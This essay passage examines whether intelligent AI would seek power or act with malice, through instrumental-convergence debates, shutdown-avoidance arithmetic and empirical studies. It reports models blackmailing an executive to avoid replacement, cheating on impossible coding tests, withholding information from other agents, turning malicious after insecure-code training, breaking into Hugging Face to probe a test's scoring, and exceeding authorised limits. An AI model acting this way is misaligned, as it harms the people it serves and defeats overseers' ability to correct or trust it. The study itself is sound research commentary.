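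People also inferred low intelligence from bad character. The 695 participants in one study rated immoral characters as less intelligent than moral ones, and an immoral man as considerably less intelligent than an immoral AI (d = 0.71). Pritzker told the graduates to judge cruel people in much the same way, but the correlations between intelligence and bad character in real people are mostly weak.

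Myers and Everett accept that more capable AI systems now tend to agree more closely with human moral judgements. They attribute this mainly to developers' expensive safety training, and they worry that people who credit intelligence instead will see less need to pay for that training.

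## Would a capable agent seek control without malice or fear?

A machine could have aims that people dislike and still leave them alone. Whether it would try to control them depends on where the wish for control comes from. Some researchers think this wish evolved in certain animals and that machines will lack it. Others think control is so useful that an agent with almost any goal would have a reason to seek it, even if it felt no hatred, fear or love of power.

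### Hens, orangutans and clever subordinates

In 2019, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* that intelligence is only a means to a goal and doesn't create a wish to dominate, any more than horns do. They think people confuse the two because, among our primate ancestors, intelligence helped individuals win high rank, and high rank helped them have offspring. Machines didn't evolve by natural selection, so they had no need to develop a survival instinct.

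Zador and LeCun pointed out that female Asian elephants live in close groups without a clear hierarchy, and that orangutans live mostly alone. Both species are highly intelligent, and in both, males do most of the fighting, which is over females. They concluded that seeking dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

LeCun has kept to this view. In a 2023 social media post, he said that chimpanzees, baboons and wolves have a drive to dominate because they live in hierarchical groups, and that orangutans lack it because they don't live in such groups. He compared future AI systems to staff who are cleverer than the politician they work for but don't want the politician's job. According to ThePrint's *Why ‘Godfather of AI’ Yann LeCun isn’t worried about LLMs developing superintelligence* (2026), he told a conference in India in February 2026 that people want to dominate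 because they are social animals who crave prestige. He said machines would want to dominate only if people hardwired the desire into them.

Research on animals supports part of this. Dominance doesn't take much intelligence, since even hens form hierarchies. The phrase "pecking order" comes from Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe's studies of them in the 1920s. Dominance can also differ greatly between closely related species of similar intelligence. Male chimpanzees dominate females, whereas female bonobos form alliances and often outrank males, which suggests that testosterone is too simple an explanation.

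Orangutans are a weaker example than LeCun suggests. Males often force females to mate with them. In Sumatra, some females drive others away from fruiting fig trees, and in 2014 researchers in Borneo saw a female and a male attack another female, who died from her injuries. An animal can behave like this without wanting rank, since a female who chases a rival from a fig tree may just want the figs.

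Intelligence also helps an animal that does want rank. In the 1960s, Jane Goodall watched a low-ranking chimpanzee called Mike reach the top of his group by banging empty kerosene cans together, which frightened the bigger males.

Most clever staff leave their bosses in charge, but they usually share some of their bosses' aims, and the law would punish them for seizing control. Years of obedience can also end suddenly. In August 1973, Chile's president, Salvador Allende, put Augusto Pinochet in command of the army, believing him loyal. Pinochet overthrew him less than three weeks later.

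### A robot that only wants to fetch coffee

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had already given the main reply to LeCun in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008). He argued that even a robot built only to play chess would resist anyone who tried to switch it off, because it can't win games while off. For similar reasons, it would try to get more computing power, improve itself and stop people from changing its goal, unless its designers took care to prevent this.

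Bostrom used the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. An agent that wanted only to calculate the digits of pi could use all the computers and electricity it could get. It might also have reason to remove people who could interfere.

After Zador and LeCun's article came out, the computer scientist Stuart Russell challenged them online with the example of an even simpler machine, a robot that values nothing except fetching coffee. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. In Russell's example, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that a person nearby will switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Pressing the button raises the robot's chance of delivering the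 coffee from 99.9 to 100 per cent, and the robot presses it because it values nothing else.

LeCun replied that nobody clever enough to build a superintelligent machine would be stupid enough to give it such a goal without safeguards, just as nobody builds cars without brakes. A simple safeguard would work here. If the designers set a penalty for harming the person that is greater than the value of a thousandth of a coffee, the robot will leave the button alone. But it might then lock the door to keep people from reaching its switch, unless the designers have also guarded against that. When Zador suggested that a very powerful robot could protect its switch with a force field instead of killing people, Russell answered that he wanted to avoid that too.

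LeCun and Russell also disagreed about how easily people could correct a bad goal. LeCun said that Facebook had stopped selecting posts to maximise clicks several years earlier. Russell took this as proof that Facebook had started with the wrong goal. Both points are fair, but correcting a goal later works only if the machine lets people change it, and Omohundro argued that a machine would have a reason to prevent that.

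LeCun added that instrumental goals motivate more weakly than built-in ones. Otherwise, he argued, orangutans would dominate each other. That may be true of animals, but a machine that calculates which action best serves its goal doesn't need a separate motive for each step toward it.

### Why three goals out of four favour staying on

The AI researcher Alexander Turner, who blogs as TurnTrout, complained in his *review of debate on instrumental convergence* that both sides had missed the real question, which was how likely it is that seeking power is an agent's best policy, or that a machine will learn to seek power.

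A small example shows how to calculate such a likelihood. Suppose an agent's operators are about to switch it off. If it lets them, it will stay off for good. If it stops them, it can spend the rest of its existence painting, playing chess or counting stars. There are 24 ways to rank these four outcomes, and each outcome comes top in six of them:

| Favourite outcome | Rankings | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
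| Being off | 6 | Let them switch it off |
| Painting | 6 | Stay on |
| Playing chess | 6 | Stay on |
| Counting stars | 6 | Stay on |

If the agent's goal ranks the outcomes at random, staying on is best in 18 of the 24 possible rankings, or three in four. If it had 99 activities to choose from, staying on would be best in 99 cases out of 100. The agent usually prefers something it can do only while it is on, so it doesn't have to fear being off to have a reason to stay on.

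Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a more general result in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They define an agent's power in a situation as, roughly, how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. Suppose a goal gives each outcome a random value between 0 and 1. An agent that has been permanently shut down has only one outcome, worth 1/2 on average. An agent that can pick the best of three outcomes gets 3/4 on average, so it has more power.

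To see what most goals favour, Turner and colleagues take any goal and shuffle the values it gives to outcomes in every possible way. They prove that at least as many of the shuffled goals favour ending up in some other state as favour being switched off. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most goals, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score, favour avoiding the ghosts because the player can do more by staying alive.

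The shutdown result relies on several assumptions:

- The world has a finite number of situations, and the agent always knows which one it is in.
- The agent always makes the best possible choice for its goal, whereas real machines learn imperfectly.
- It cares only about its average reward over an endless future, so it doesn't mind short-term costs.
- Being off is a single situation that it can never leave, and it could settle permanently in others instead.
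- Every shuffled goal counts equally, although designers don't choose goals by shuffling.

Turner and colleagues discuss several of these limits themselves. They conjecture, but do not prove, that such agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others. They also say they don't yet understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower anyone else.

### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

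In *Instrumental divergence*, Gallow (2024) criticises Bostrom for inferring that an agent is likely to pursue resources from the claim that they would be useful to it. Gallow points out that a billion dollars would help most people achieve their aims, but few try to become billionaires, because it would take too much time and would probably fail. Similarly, a robot that wants to bring someone milk as soon as possible has no reason to stockpile resources first, since that would delay the milk.

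Gallow also considers agents with random desires, but finds no bias towards either option in a single choice between two. Suppose that in the earlier example a die roll decides whether the agent paints, plays chess or counts stars. The agent now compares being off with the average value of the three activities, which is as likely to be worse as better, so the chance that it prefers to stay on falls from three in four to one in two. Staying on had an advantage only because the agent could choose what to do next.

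Gallow finds that when there are later choices, an agent with random desires is more likely to keep them open. It is also more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance and, in many cases, acts that preserve its desires. But an agent that likes to have more choices won't necessarily protect itself. Suppose it can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. In Gallow's model, an agent with random desires is more likely to play, because playing leads to more choices. Killing everyone might also leave it with fewer choices, since other agents create many of the decisions it would face.

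Gallow's argument undermines the claim that almost any goal leads to conquest, but it still leaves a tendency to resist people who want to change the agent's goals. Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a colleague dispute that tendency too in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They argue that rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals, because an agent isn't irrational for failing to pursue a goal it has dropped. But before dropping the goal, the agent can see that doing so will make the goal harder to achieve.

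Sometimes it isn't clear which option gives an agent more power. A politician can't tell whether a fortune or a large following would give her more power until she knows what she wants to do with it. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) therefore concludes that instrumental convergence contains some truth but may not predict much. He thinks it predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which would be useful for almost any goal.

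Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that a machine would disempower humanity for the sake of its goals only if it cared remarkably little about the consequences for humans. Thorstad himself could use more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people.

Thorstad also criticises the practice of counting goals. He imagines replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has five states and the agent could otherwise paint, play chess or count stars, five of its eight possible favourites are in Dreamland, so with most random goals it would choose to go there. Thorstad suspects that a sensible agent would see that the five states are much the same. If so, the number of outcomes is a poor guide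 to what the agent would do. Similarly, someone who can help an old woman across the road or rob her doesn't become more dangerous because he could also blackmail or murder her.

This is a good reason not to treat three in four as a forecast about machines that people have trained, but it doesn't show that the training will work. Thorstad takes some comfort from the moral understanding of language models. He asked GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, and it said it would not give everyone tumours to speed up the research. But a model that gives the right answer to a question may still do the wrong thing in the middle of a task.

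An agent might also want some power without wanting it enough to destroy everyone else. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare such an agent to a state, which can seek power without wiping out every competitor because it may care at least a little about people abroad. Such restraint makes extinction less likely but does little to rule out domination. The Spartans, for example, dominated the helots but did not want to exterminate them, because they needed them to work the land.

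### Why clever people don't run the world

Even a brilliant agent that wants control may fail to get it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2026 that people confuse intelligence with power. He said that defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived, while defining it as skill at abstract reasoning would mean that the most powerful people don't have the most of it. Patel thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get large numbers of people to work together. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire.

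Intelligence helps people rise, up to a point. In 2018, Renée Adams and colleagues reported that the typical head of a large Swedish company had scored in about the top sixth of men on the army's intelligence test, well above average but far from the very top.

Patel's argument makes it less plausible that a single machine could take over the world just by outthinking everyone. It doesn't rule out machines gaining power in the usual way, from people who give them authority because they are useful. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete other firms by ordinary commercial means. People can also copy software, so one capable system could become thousands that work together, which is the kind of advantage Trevithick's country had and he lacked.

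### What chickens show about domination

People kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, most of them chickens. Few farmers hate or fear chickens. In most countries, hatcheries that supply egg farms kill male chicks soon after they hatch, because males don't lay eggs and these breeds grow too slowly to be worth raising for meat. The hatcheries gain nothing from the chicks' suffering and would presumably be happy to breed only females.

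This is domination, but whether it is also evil depends on how much an animal's suffering matters and whether people have a good excuse for causing it.

Fear and hatred do affect how people treat some animals. Farmers have often killed wolves out of both, and governments order the slaughter of whole flocks for fear of bird flu. People who eat meat aren't always indifferent to animals, either. In an experiment published in 2010, Steve Loughnan and colleagues gave some people beef and others nuts. Afterwards, those who had eaten beef expressed moral concern for fewer animals than those who had eaten nuts, perhaps to justify having eaten it.

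Farming shows that intelligent beings can dominate others on an enormous scale for food and profit, but it's much weaker evidence about what machines would do. People evolved to eat meat and eggs, so they wanted these foods before they kept animals, whereas a machine has no obvious use for human bodies.

Orangutans may be a better comparison than chickens. They are LeCun's favourite example of an intelligent animal that doesn't seek to dominate, but they also show what can happen when a more capable species wants the same land. Borneo lost more than 100,000 orangutans between 1999 and 2015, partly to hunters and partly because companies cleared the forest for timber and palm oil.

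Unlike orangutans and chickens, people can also influence the goals of the machines they build and train, and they can bargain.

### Could a machine have a counterpart of fear?

The button experiments showed that people who would prefer peace may attack because they expect to be attacked. A machine could have the same expectation without feeling afraid. People who can switch it off or retrain it threaten its goals, and a machine that might resist threatens those people. Zador thought the risk of retaliation would deter a robot from killing people, and suggested building armed "protector robots" to defend them. These might deter it, but they might also convince it to strike first.

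In "AI Rights for Human Safety" (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that if highly capable machines have goals people don't share, the two sides will by default face a prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting means trying to disable the other side. This is worse than the situation of Schelling's householder and burglar, because trust alone wouldn't prevent an attack.

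As a remedy, Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for damages, as companies can. They think that a right not to suffer needless harm, like the one some animals have, would do little to prevent conflict, and that trade would do more because each side would lose future profits by attacking.

Suppose peace would last ten years on average and a successful attack is worth 20 to the attacker. If peace is worth 1 a year to each side, ten years of it are worth only 10 to the attacker, who gains more by attacking. If trade raises the value of peace to 3 a year, ten years are worth 30, and the would-be attacker gains more by keeping the peace.

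But trade protects people only while they have something worth buying, which is the problem Fox illustrated with horses. A machine much better than people at everything might still gain by hiring them for the tasks where its advantage is smallest, but the wages might be too low to live on, and the machine might prefer to use their land for something else.

Property rights could also make a later attack easier, because a machine could use its profits to buy factories, energy and influence. People and machines may not form two opposing sides. A government might ally with a machine against a rival government, and two machines with different goals might have as much reason to distrust each other as to distrust people.

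Salib and Goldstein's argument also assumes that the machine cares about what it would lose. A machine that was content to let people switch it off or change its goals would have no reason to strike first. Designers might prefer to build that kind of machine rather than give machines rights, but Omohundro's chess robot shows why this is difficult. The robot would have to try hard to win every game, yet not mind if someone switched it off one move before checkmate.

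## What does the behaviour of AI systems show so far?

Researchers can now test some of these ideas on AI systems. Most of the evidence comes from large language models, which learn to predict the next word in a huge body of mostly human writing and then get further training to act as assistants. They are an odd test case because much of what they do imitates people. But researchers can make a model reason for longer, retrain it or alter its internal workings, and then see whether it behaves better or worse.

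### Does reasoning make models more selfish?

If people did wrong because they reasoned badly, we might expect models that reason more to treat others better. Li and Shirado (2025) tested this in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* with a public goods game. Four players each decide whether to keep their points or put them in a common pot, which the experimenters double and share equally among all four. If you put in 100 points, you get only 50 back, so you do better by keeping your points whatever the others do. But if everybody puts in 100, each player ends up with 200.

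Li and Shirado found that OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered straight away, but in only 33 when they had it break the decision into 15 steps first. Asking it to reconsider its first answer reduced contributions by a similar amount.

Li and Shirado also studied reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The table shows how often each model cooperated in 100 trials.

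| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 (OpenAI) | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking (Google) | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking (Anthropic) | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

In a version with ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1 players earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on GPT-4o's contributions, but groups with more o1 players earned less overall.

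Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found much the same in a longer game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, each receiving 20 tokens per round, and could join a group whose members rewarded or punished one another. Llama-3.3-70B, a model without special training in reasoning, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 that people contributed in an earlier experiment with similar rules. OpenAI's o1-mini contributed 5.4. In one round it wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff.

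The results count against the idea that better reasoning produces kindness by itself. Still, keeping a few imaginary tokens isn't evil, and nobody suffered when o1-mini did it.

### Ability or training?

These comparisons don't show that intelligence makes models selfish either, because o1 and GPT-4o differ in more than ability, as any two models do. OpenAI trained o1 to solve problems with correct answers, such as those in mathematics and programming. That may have taught it to treat a game as another problem to solve, by maximising its own score.

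*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. The models differed little in how well they competed and coordinated, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. (People cooperate about 37 per cent of the time when they play a prisoner's dilemma once.) Which developer made a model explained more of this variation than the model's size, reasoning ability or generation.

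Cooperation also changed in different directions as different developers improved their models. It fell from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent among OpenAI's smaller models and rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent among Google's. Anthropic's cheapest models cooperated about 40 per cent of the time and its most capable ones about 70 per cent. Results from a single developer are therefore not enough to show whether progress makes AI more or less selfish.

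The exact percentages should be treated with some caution. The nine most advanced models played only against fixed strategies, such as always defecting, and only once in each combination of game and strategy. Most of the cheaper models also played against one another. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 per cent of the time after its partner had cooperated and 5 per cent after its partner had defected, so its overall score depended heavily on its partners.

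A better test is to make the same model reason more, since its training then stays the same. Three such comparisons gave different results. With more reasoning, GPT-4o contributed far less, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet contributed slightly less often, 93 times in 100 instead of 99. OpenAI's o3-mini contributed more. Its average rose from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens as Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues raised its reasoning effort from low to high, though the 12.6 figure comes from a single run.

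Even GPT-4o's fall may not be due to reasoning alone. The model wrote its own list of steps, and in one trial the last step was to "ensure self-interest". No one had given it that aim, so its reasoning had added a goal as well as working out how to reach one.

### Cooperation as a calculation

In more recent experiments, reasoning models cooperate when they have something to gain from it. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) found that every model tested except the older GPT-4o almost always defected in a single-round prisoner's dilemma. But when told how similar the other player was to them, the models switched to full cooperation once the similarity score reached somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent.

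A simple calculation shows why a selfish player might do this. Suppose *s* is the chance that your partner makes the same choice as you. With the points from the student experiment, where mutual cooperation earned 48 each and mutual defection 25, your average results are:

Cooperate: 48 × *s* + 12 × (1 − *s*) = 12 + 36*s*

Defect: 25 × *s* + 50 × (1 − *s*) = 50 − 25*s*

Cooperating is better when the probability *s* is above about 0.62. A similarity score isn't quite the same as this probability. Philosophers also disagree about whether the argument is sound, because your choice doesn't cause your partner's. Some models cooperated when they learned only that a score existed, which the calculation doesn't explain. Still, the sharp switch looks more like the result of calculation than of affection for similar machines.

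Reputation has a similar effect. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), models could gossip publicly about how others had behaved. They generally cooperated more when future rounds counted for more, especially the reasoning models. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found that reasoning models responded more than other models to their partner's strategy. They also cooperated every time in a "harmony game", where cooperating is in each player's own interest, while models without reasoning sometimes didn't.

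A player who defects in the last round of a repeated game can't be punished, so that round helps to separate calculated cooperation from a more general willingness to cooperate. In Affonso's ten-round games, Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the tenth, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for people. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's training made cooperation a goal in itself, but he admits the model may just have failed to account for the game ending.

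Gemini behaves like Kant's intelligent devils, who keep the law as long as it protects them. Anyone who watched only the first nine rounds would think both models were cooperative.

### When helping costs nothing

Selfishness can't explain every failure to help. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) had ten copies of a model work on tasks that each needed four pieces of information, most of which other copies held. They instructed every agent to maximise the group's total revenue. An agent lost nothing by sending information and kept its own copy. A simple program that requested all the information it needed and fulfilled every request finished about 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

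Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79 per cent of that total. OpenAI's o3 reached 17 per cent, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50 per cent. Across eight models, the correlation between general ability and performance was 0.16. This is only weak evidence that the two are unconnected, because with eight models the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8.

Yadav and colleagues tested whether o3 was incompetent or unhelpful by automating half of the job at a time. When a program answered all requests, o3 reached 95 per cent of the maximum, so it could ask for information and complete tasks. When a program made the requests and o3 had to answer them, it reached only 15 per cent. The models' written reasoning included explicit decisions to withhold information, as if they were competing with the other agents. A small bonus for sharing helped models that withheld information in this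 way.

The results for o3-mini are harder to interpret. In the ordinary version it sent 95 pieces of information for every 100 requests, yet it reached only 17 per cent when the requests were automatic. Perhaps it coped badly with a flood of requests, which would be a failure of competence. But o3 answered only 60 per cent of requests even in the ordinary version, although it was able to help and had been instructed to.

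### Knowing what is right and doing it

More capable models seem to know more about ethics. In a 2025 study, Danica Dillion and colleagues asked Americans to judge advice on moral dilemmas from GPT-4o and from Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who writes the New York Times's ethics column. Participants rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral and trustworthy. This shows that a model can write moral advice people approve of, but it doesn't show that the model would follow that advice.

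More capable AI models resembled the ethics professors in a 2024 study by Richard Ren and colleagues. They scored higher on a test of moral knowledge, but they didn't behave more ethically in text adventure games that rewarded players for lying and gaining power.

There is some evidence that recent models also behave better. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, a report on the model's abilities and safety published in June 2026, ranks the model's behaviour ahead of that of most earlier Claude models, though slightly behind that of its predecessor, Mythos Preview. Anthropic was judging its own product. It also works hard to train its models to behave well, so we can't tell from their improvement how ability would have affected their behaviour without that training.

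The same report says that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve what a user wants. When Anthropic's researchers examined the model's internal activity during these actions, they found signs that it represented them as transgressions. If they read the activity correctly, the model noticed that it was crossing a line and did so anyway, which is a counterexample, at least for machines, to Socrates's view that wrongdoing comes from ignorance.

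A capable model, like a capable official, can behave well on average and still pose a risk. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Mythos Preview reportedly made the usual mistakes less often than any earlier model, but that its failures could matter more.

### Will a capable model fail by plan or by accident?

When a model does something its users don't want, it may be pursuing the wrong goal or simply behaving erratically. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure the difference by giving models the same task at least 30 times. They divided a model's errors into two parts:

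error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues call the share of error due to variance "incoherence". For example, a bathroom scale that always reads 3 kg too heavy has an average squared error of 9, all of it bias. A scale that reads 3 kg too heavy half the time and 3 kg too light the other half has the same average squared error, but its readings are right on average, so all of its error is variance. A model that consistently pursues the wrong goal should resemble the first scale, and a "hot mess" should resemble the second.

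Hägele and colleagues tested several models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors became. Size had mixed effects. In one family of models, larger versions were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but equally or less coherent on the hardest. They conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

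If so, much of the harm from AI would come from unreliability, which is a limitation but a different one from low intelligence. But incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can be misleading. Suppose a small model has an error of 10, with 6 from bias and 4 from variance, and a large model has an error of 4, with 1 from bias and 3 from variance. The large model is more incoherent (75 per cent, compared with 40), even though it is less erratic and less biased.

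Varied behaviour can also serve a constant aim. If a burglar robs a different house every night, his next target is hard to predict, but he always wants money. Most of the tasks in the study had a correct answer, and measuring how far a model strays from that answer can't show whether the model is pursuing some other goal in many different ways.

### Desperate, calm and nervous

The fear thesis is harder to test on machines, because nobody knows whether they feel anything. But a model that has read millions of stories about frightened people might have learned to act like one. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for traces of this inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. They work at Anthropic, which made the model. Their method was roughly this:

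1. They chose 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "afraid" and "desperate", and had the model write 1,200 short stories about each one.
2. They fed the stories back into the model and recorded its internal activity, which is a long list of numbers, at each point in the text. They then averaged the activity for each emotion.
3. From each average, they subtracted the average across all the emotions, leaving what was distinctive about that one. They also removed patterns that were common in text with no emotional content.

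The result for each emotion is an "emotion vector", a direction in which the model's activity moves when that emotion is relevant. For example, as the dose of a painkiller that a user claimed to have taken increased, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. Researchers can also "steer" the model by adding a vector to its activity, or subtracting it, while the model runs.

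*Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic's summary of its study, describes a blackmail test in which the model played an email assistant at an invented company. The model read that another AI system was about to replace it, and that the executive responsible was having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed him in 22 per cent of runs across scenarios like this one. Blackmail increased when researchers added the concept "desperate" to the model's internal activity, and decreased when they added "calm". The released version rarely blackmails, and Anthropic does not claim that the model feels anything.

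The model behaved worse when the researchers strengthened its representation of desperation, which seems to support the fear thesis. But weakening the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail. The researchers suggest that this removed the model's hesitation, much as people who fear punishment less may be quicker to do harm. A moderate amount of "anger" increased blackmail too, while a large amount led the model to tell the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage.

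Changing the situation is a more direct test than changing the vectors. Anthropic introduced the blackmail test in a 2025 study of 16 models from several developers. Some blackmailed the executive when he threatened to replace them, even with a model that would pursue the same goals. They behaved normally when nobody threatened them and their goals didn't conflict with the company's. This resembles the button experiment in which nearly all the attacks stopped once the other player was harmless.

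The blackmail results support only cautious conclusions. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed about 55 per cent of the time when it wrote that the situation was real, but only about 7 per cent when it wrote that it was in a test. Many models wrote that blackmail was unethical and then did it anyway. The models may also have been finishing the story that the emails seemed to set up, in which a cornered character discovers a powerful man's secret.

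### Emotions or situations?

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, raises a similar doubt about the vectors. People describe situations in emotional language, so a vector that researchers extract from stories about desperation might represent having few options left. Steering with it would still change what the model does, but the change would come from the represented situation rather than from anything like an emotion.

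Peiris points to a programming test whose requirements were impossible to meet honestly. Adding "desperate" made the model cheat more, in some cases while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. Subtracting "calm" also made it cheat more, but with outbursts in capital letters. She argues that if desperation were driving the cheating, the model should have sounded desperate when "desperate" was added. This isn't conclusive, because a desperate person can hide their desperation.

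Peiris's other evidence is that adding positive emotions to Claude Mythos Preview increased destructive actions, while adding negative ones led to more deliberation. A simple fear thesis would predict the opposite. Adding a vector for perfectionism, which isn't an emotion, had the same cautious effect as adding one for paranoia. Peiris warns that attributing one kind of misbehaviour to desperation and another to cheerfulness would make the emotional explanation hard to refute, which was Popper's objection to Adler's theory.

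She proposes checking whether the emotion vectors are active when a model conceals what it has done. Researchers using another method found representations of concealment and avoiding suspicion in two episodes with Mythos Preview. If the emotion vectors were inactive in those episodes, monitoring a model only for signs of desperation would miss some of its most worrying behaviour.

Peiris also mentions an experiment from February 2026 in which three leading models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated crises. The models might have been acting on something like Schelling's logic of surprise attack, but they might equally have been imitating the many stories in which a crisis ends in escalation, which would not require anything like fear.

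### Teaching a model malice

An ideal test of whether malice depends on ability would change only the values of a capable, well-behaved model. Jan Betley and colleagues came close to running this test by accident in early 2025, when they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gives a user code with security holes and doesn't mention them. None of the examples involved discussion of ethics, politics or AI.

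The retrained model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. It said that AI should enslave humans, gave dangerous advice to someone who was bored, and chose leading Nazis as dinner guests. On eight questions selected by Betley and colleagues, it gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. On a wider set of questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent. They called the effect "emergent misalignment".

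When the user in the examples asked for insecure code to teach a class about security, training on the same code produced almost no malicious answers, so the code alone wasn't responsible. The original examples implied that the assistant would quietly harm the person it was supposed to help, and the model seems to have learned this.

The effect doesn't seem to depend on a model being very weak or very strong. In the original study, GPT-4o was more affected than the older GPT-3.5, and the smaller GPT-4o mini was hardly affected at all. In a fuller account published in *Nature* in January 2026, Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4.1, a more capable model, gave malicious answers in about half of cases. But in "Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment" (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and their colleagues produced the effect in far smaller models by training them on other material, such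 as bad medical advice. So the smaller models in the first study may have been less affected because of their training examples, not because they were too simple to become malicious.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues also trained models whose answers were coherent 99 per cent of the time, so the malice didn't come from a general breakdown. Coherence is a weak test of ability, and retraining could still have made the models somewhat less capable. But a few thousand examples were enough to turn helpful answers into hostile ones without making the models stupid, as we would expect from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Someone reading only the malicious answers would have no good reason to think a less capable model had written them.

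It is unclear whether this is malice in the full sense. A model that writes that humans should be slaves may not want anything, just as a novelist can write the same line for a villain without meaning it. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI found internal patterns in retrained models that correspond to something like a villain's character. Strengthening or weakening these patterns changed how malicious the answers were. Training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour was enough to restore the model.

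These results give some reason for optimism about AI. If a model that picks up one bad habit can take on a bad character overall, it must have learned from human writing that such traits go together, and good habits might spread in the same way. Railton's suggestion that moral sensitivity comes with broad ability would then be partly right for models that learn from people. But these models evidently also learned what villains are like, and a small amount of training determined whether they behaved like villains.

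### What the agents were after

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked.

If METR is right, the agents' main motive was neither hatred of Hugging Face nor fear of being switched off. The attack looks more like the case of the robot that only wants to fetch coffee, since the agents broke in as a means to an ordinary end. It also fits poorly with the view that AI failures are accidents without a goal, because hundreds of agents worked together on it. But this was a single incident, and an investigator who reads what agents wrote may mistake their stated reasons for the real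 causes of their actions.

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. A model can overstep such limits because it misunderstands them, or because it understands them but gives more weight to finishing the task. More ability would help with the first problem but could make the second worse.
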